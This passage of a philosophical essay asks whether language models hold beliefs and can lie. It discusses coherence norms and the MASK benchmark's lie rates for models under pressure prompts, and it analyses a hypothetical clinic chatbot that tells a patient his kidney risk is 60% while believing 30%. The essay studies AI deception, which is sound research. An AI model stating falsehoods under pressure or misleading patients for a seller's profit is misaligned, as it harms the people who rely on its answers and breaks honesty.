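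One argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. Pretraining shapes a network's internal states to predict text, and a state that helps with prediction serves that purpose whether or not it represents the world correctly. On this view, such states aren't beliefs, and it doesn't make sense to require them to be coherent either, because people write contradictory things and a good predictor of their text has to reflect that.

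Further training that rewards a model for truthful answers can make truth part of what its internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that developers might achieve the same result by choosing training text for its truth, or by connecting a model to a camera so that its states respond to its surroundings.

They use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to show that a model that aims at truth should have coherent credences. The score for a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth, so lower scores are better. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better score whatever the world is like. For example, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72.

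Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to a single credence function. We could extend it to an access table by treating the kidney model's 0.30 and 0.10 as two credences in the same claim. Replacing both with 0.20 improves the total score from 1.30 to 1.28 if the patient is ill, and from 0.10 to 0.08 if he is well. So, as when the trader exploited the model, the pair is open to criticism even though each row is coherent.

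If this is right, a chatbot trained for truthfulness shouldn't have the kidney model's table. But its developers may have rewarded truth only in answers to questions, not in bets, and then its betting credence might not aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that people reward what they believe to be true, which isn't quite the same as rewarding truth. Interpretationists would object to an earlier step in the argument, because they think it doesn't matter what a network's internal states are for.

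Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms about changing beliefs over time apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. That seems too strict. The coin tosses that Li and colleagues put in their prompts were evidence in the ordinary sense, and it was reasonable to ask whether the models gave them the right weight.

Incoherent answers may not be a failure of rationality even in a model that is subject to coherence norms, because the model also learned from incoherent text. To separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the text, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they controlled. The more incoherent the text was, the more incoherent the model's probabilities were. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but we would expect the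 same result from a model that was only fitting its data.

### Finding a belief to compare with a statement

A liar says something she disbelieves and intends her listener to accept it. A person who is sincerely mistaken hasn't lied, so to test for lying we have to know what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with 1,500 cases, each with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompt might ask for a made-up statistic, or for the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood.

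In most cases, Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no claims they add two questions about related details. Another language model then extracts the answer from each reply. If the neutral replies agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. If the neutral replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie.

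Among ten prominent models available in early 2025, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These rates may not hold for current systems, and they depend on how many times each prompt is run. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a case as a lie if the model lied in any run, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

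Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that it makes sense to study models' beliefs. But consistency also affects the comparison of honesty scores, because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, perhaps partly for this reason. In a wider set, models trained with more computing power tended to lie more. The relationship weakened when Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no belief, and it disappeared when they also used the ten-run measure.

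The checks don't show whether a model has a single belief state. All the belief questions are neutral, so a model with one row for neutral questions and another for pressure prompts would still pass. The kidney model could answer 30% whenever it was asked for a probability and still bet at 10%. The checks might also be too strict for someone like Lucille, who recognises Gretl's name but can't recall it. If her replies to direct and indirect questions didn't match, she would count as having no belief, even though she has information she can use for some purposes.

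The test also assumes that the neutral replies are sincere. Hofweber and colleagues say it is unclear whether we can make sense of a language model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. If we can't, we have no way to detect a model that tells the same lie under every prompt.

### A lie, a switch or a performance

Suppose a clinic that sells kidney tests uses the invented model to answer patients' messages, with instructions to encourage testing. The 70-year-old asks about his risk, and the model tells him it is 60%. In neutral conversations, it always says 30%. A method like that of Ren and colleagues would count the 60% as a lie, but if the model's beliefs are prompt-indexed, there are other possibilities:

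- The model's credence is still 0.30, and it says 60% to persuade him to buy a test. That is a lie.
- The clinic's instructions activate a row in which its credence is 0.60. It has switched belief states and is reporting the active one.
- It is playing the part of a salesman and doesn't mean to assert the figure as its own. That is a performance, although the patient may be misled.

We have to judge whether a statement is a lie by comparing it with the belief state active when the speaker makes it. If the stuck crossword solver says that no English word ends in MT, he contradicts something he believes overall but isn't lying. Since Elga and Rayo don't treat a low credence in one row as disbelief, the clearest lies are statements that conflict with both the active row and most of the others.

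This could make it too easy to excuse a model, because we can always invent a row in which it believes what it said. To justify attributing a credence of 0.60 to the model, we need to find that this credence guides its other behaviour under the clinic's instructions. For example, we could check whether its answers fit 0.60 when the clinic's accountant asks how many of 100 such patients are likely to be ill, so that she can order supplies, and when the patient asks it to drop the sales talk and tell him seriously what his risk is.

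| | Answer to the accountant | Answer to the patient's serious question |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 30 in 100 | 60% |
| Switch | 60 in 100 | 60% |
| Performance | 30 in 100 | 30% |

Each new question might activate a different row, so if the accountant's question brought back the neutral row, the switch would look like a lie. An experimenter could reduce this risk by asking the model to write a private entry in the patient's record and a reply to him in the same response. If the model recorded 30% and told him 60%, it would probably be lying. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a believer can use two belief states at once, as Stalnaker's chess player does.

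A confession can mislead for the same reason. Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers to the pressure prompts with a question designed to remove the pressure, asking whether its earlier statement was true. When evasive answers were excluded, its reports of having lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They take this as support for their method, though they note that a model may stay in the role its instructions gave it. But the follow-up question could also have restored the neutral row, which would make the earlier statement seem false even if the model had made it sincerely. Similarly, Lewis might have denied on Nassau Street what he had said about north on the train, even though he hadn't been lying.

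Ren and colleagues designed the cases to exclude some other explanations. They avoided obvious fiction and role-play, where a false statement is more likely to be a performance. They also avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, which might change the model's belief. But an instruction can activate another belief state without offering any evidence. Ren and colleagues also built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it separately.

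The distinction between lying and switching credences matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Ren and colleagues found that telling two Llama-2 models to be honest improved their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Such an instruction might stop the kidney model from lying, but a model that has switched is already reporting its active credence. It would need to learn to give the same estimate whatever the clinic wanted, much as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained small models to keep their estimates steady when payoffs changed. Until then, the clinic could profit from exaggerated risks without the model lying.
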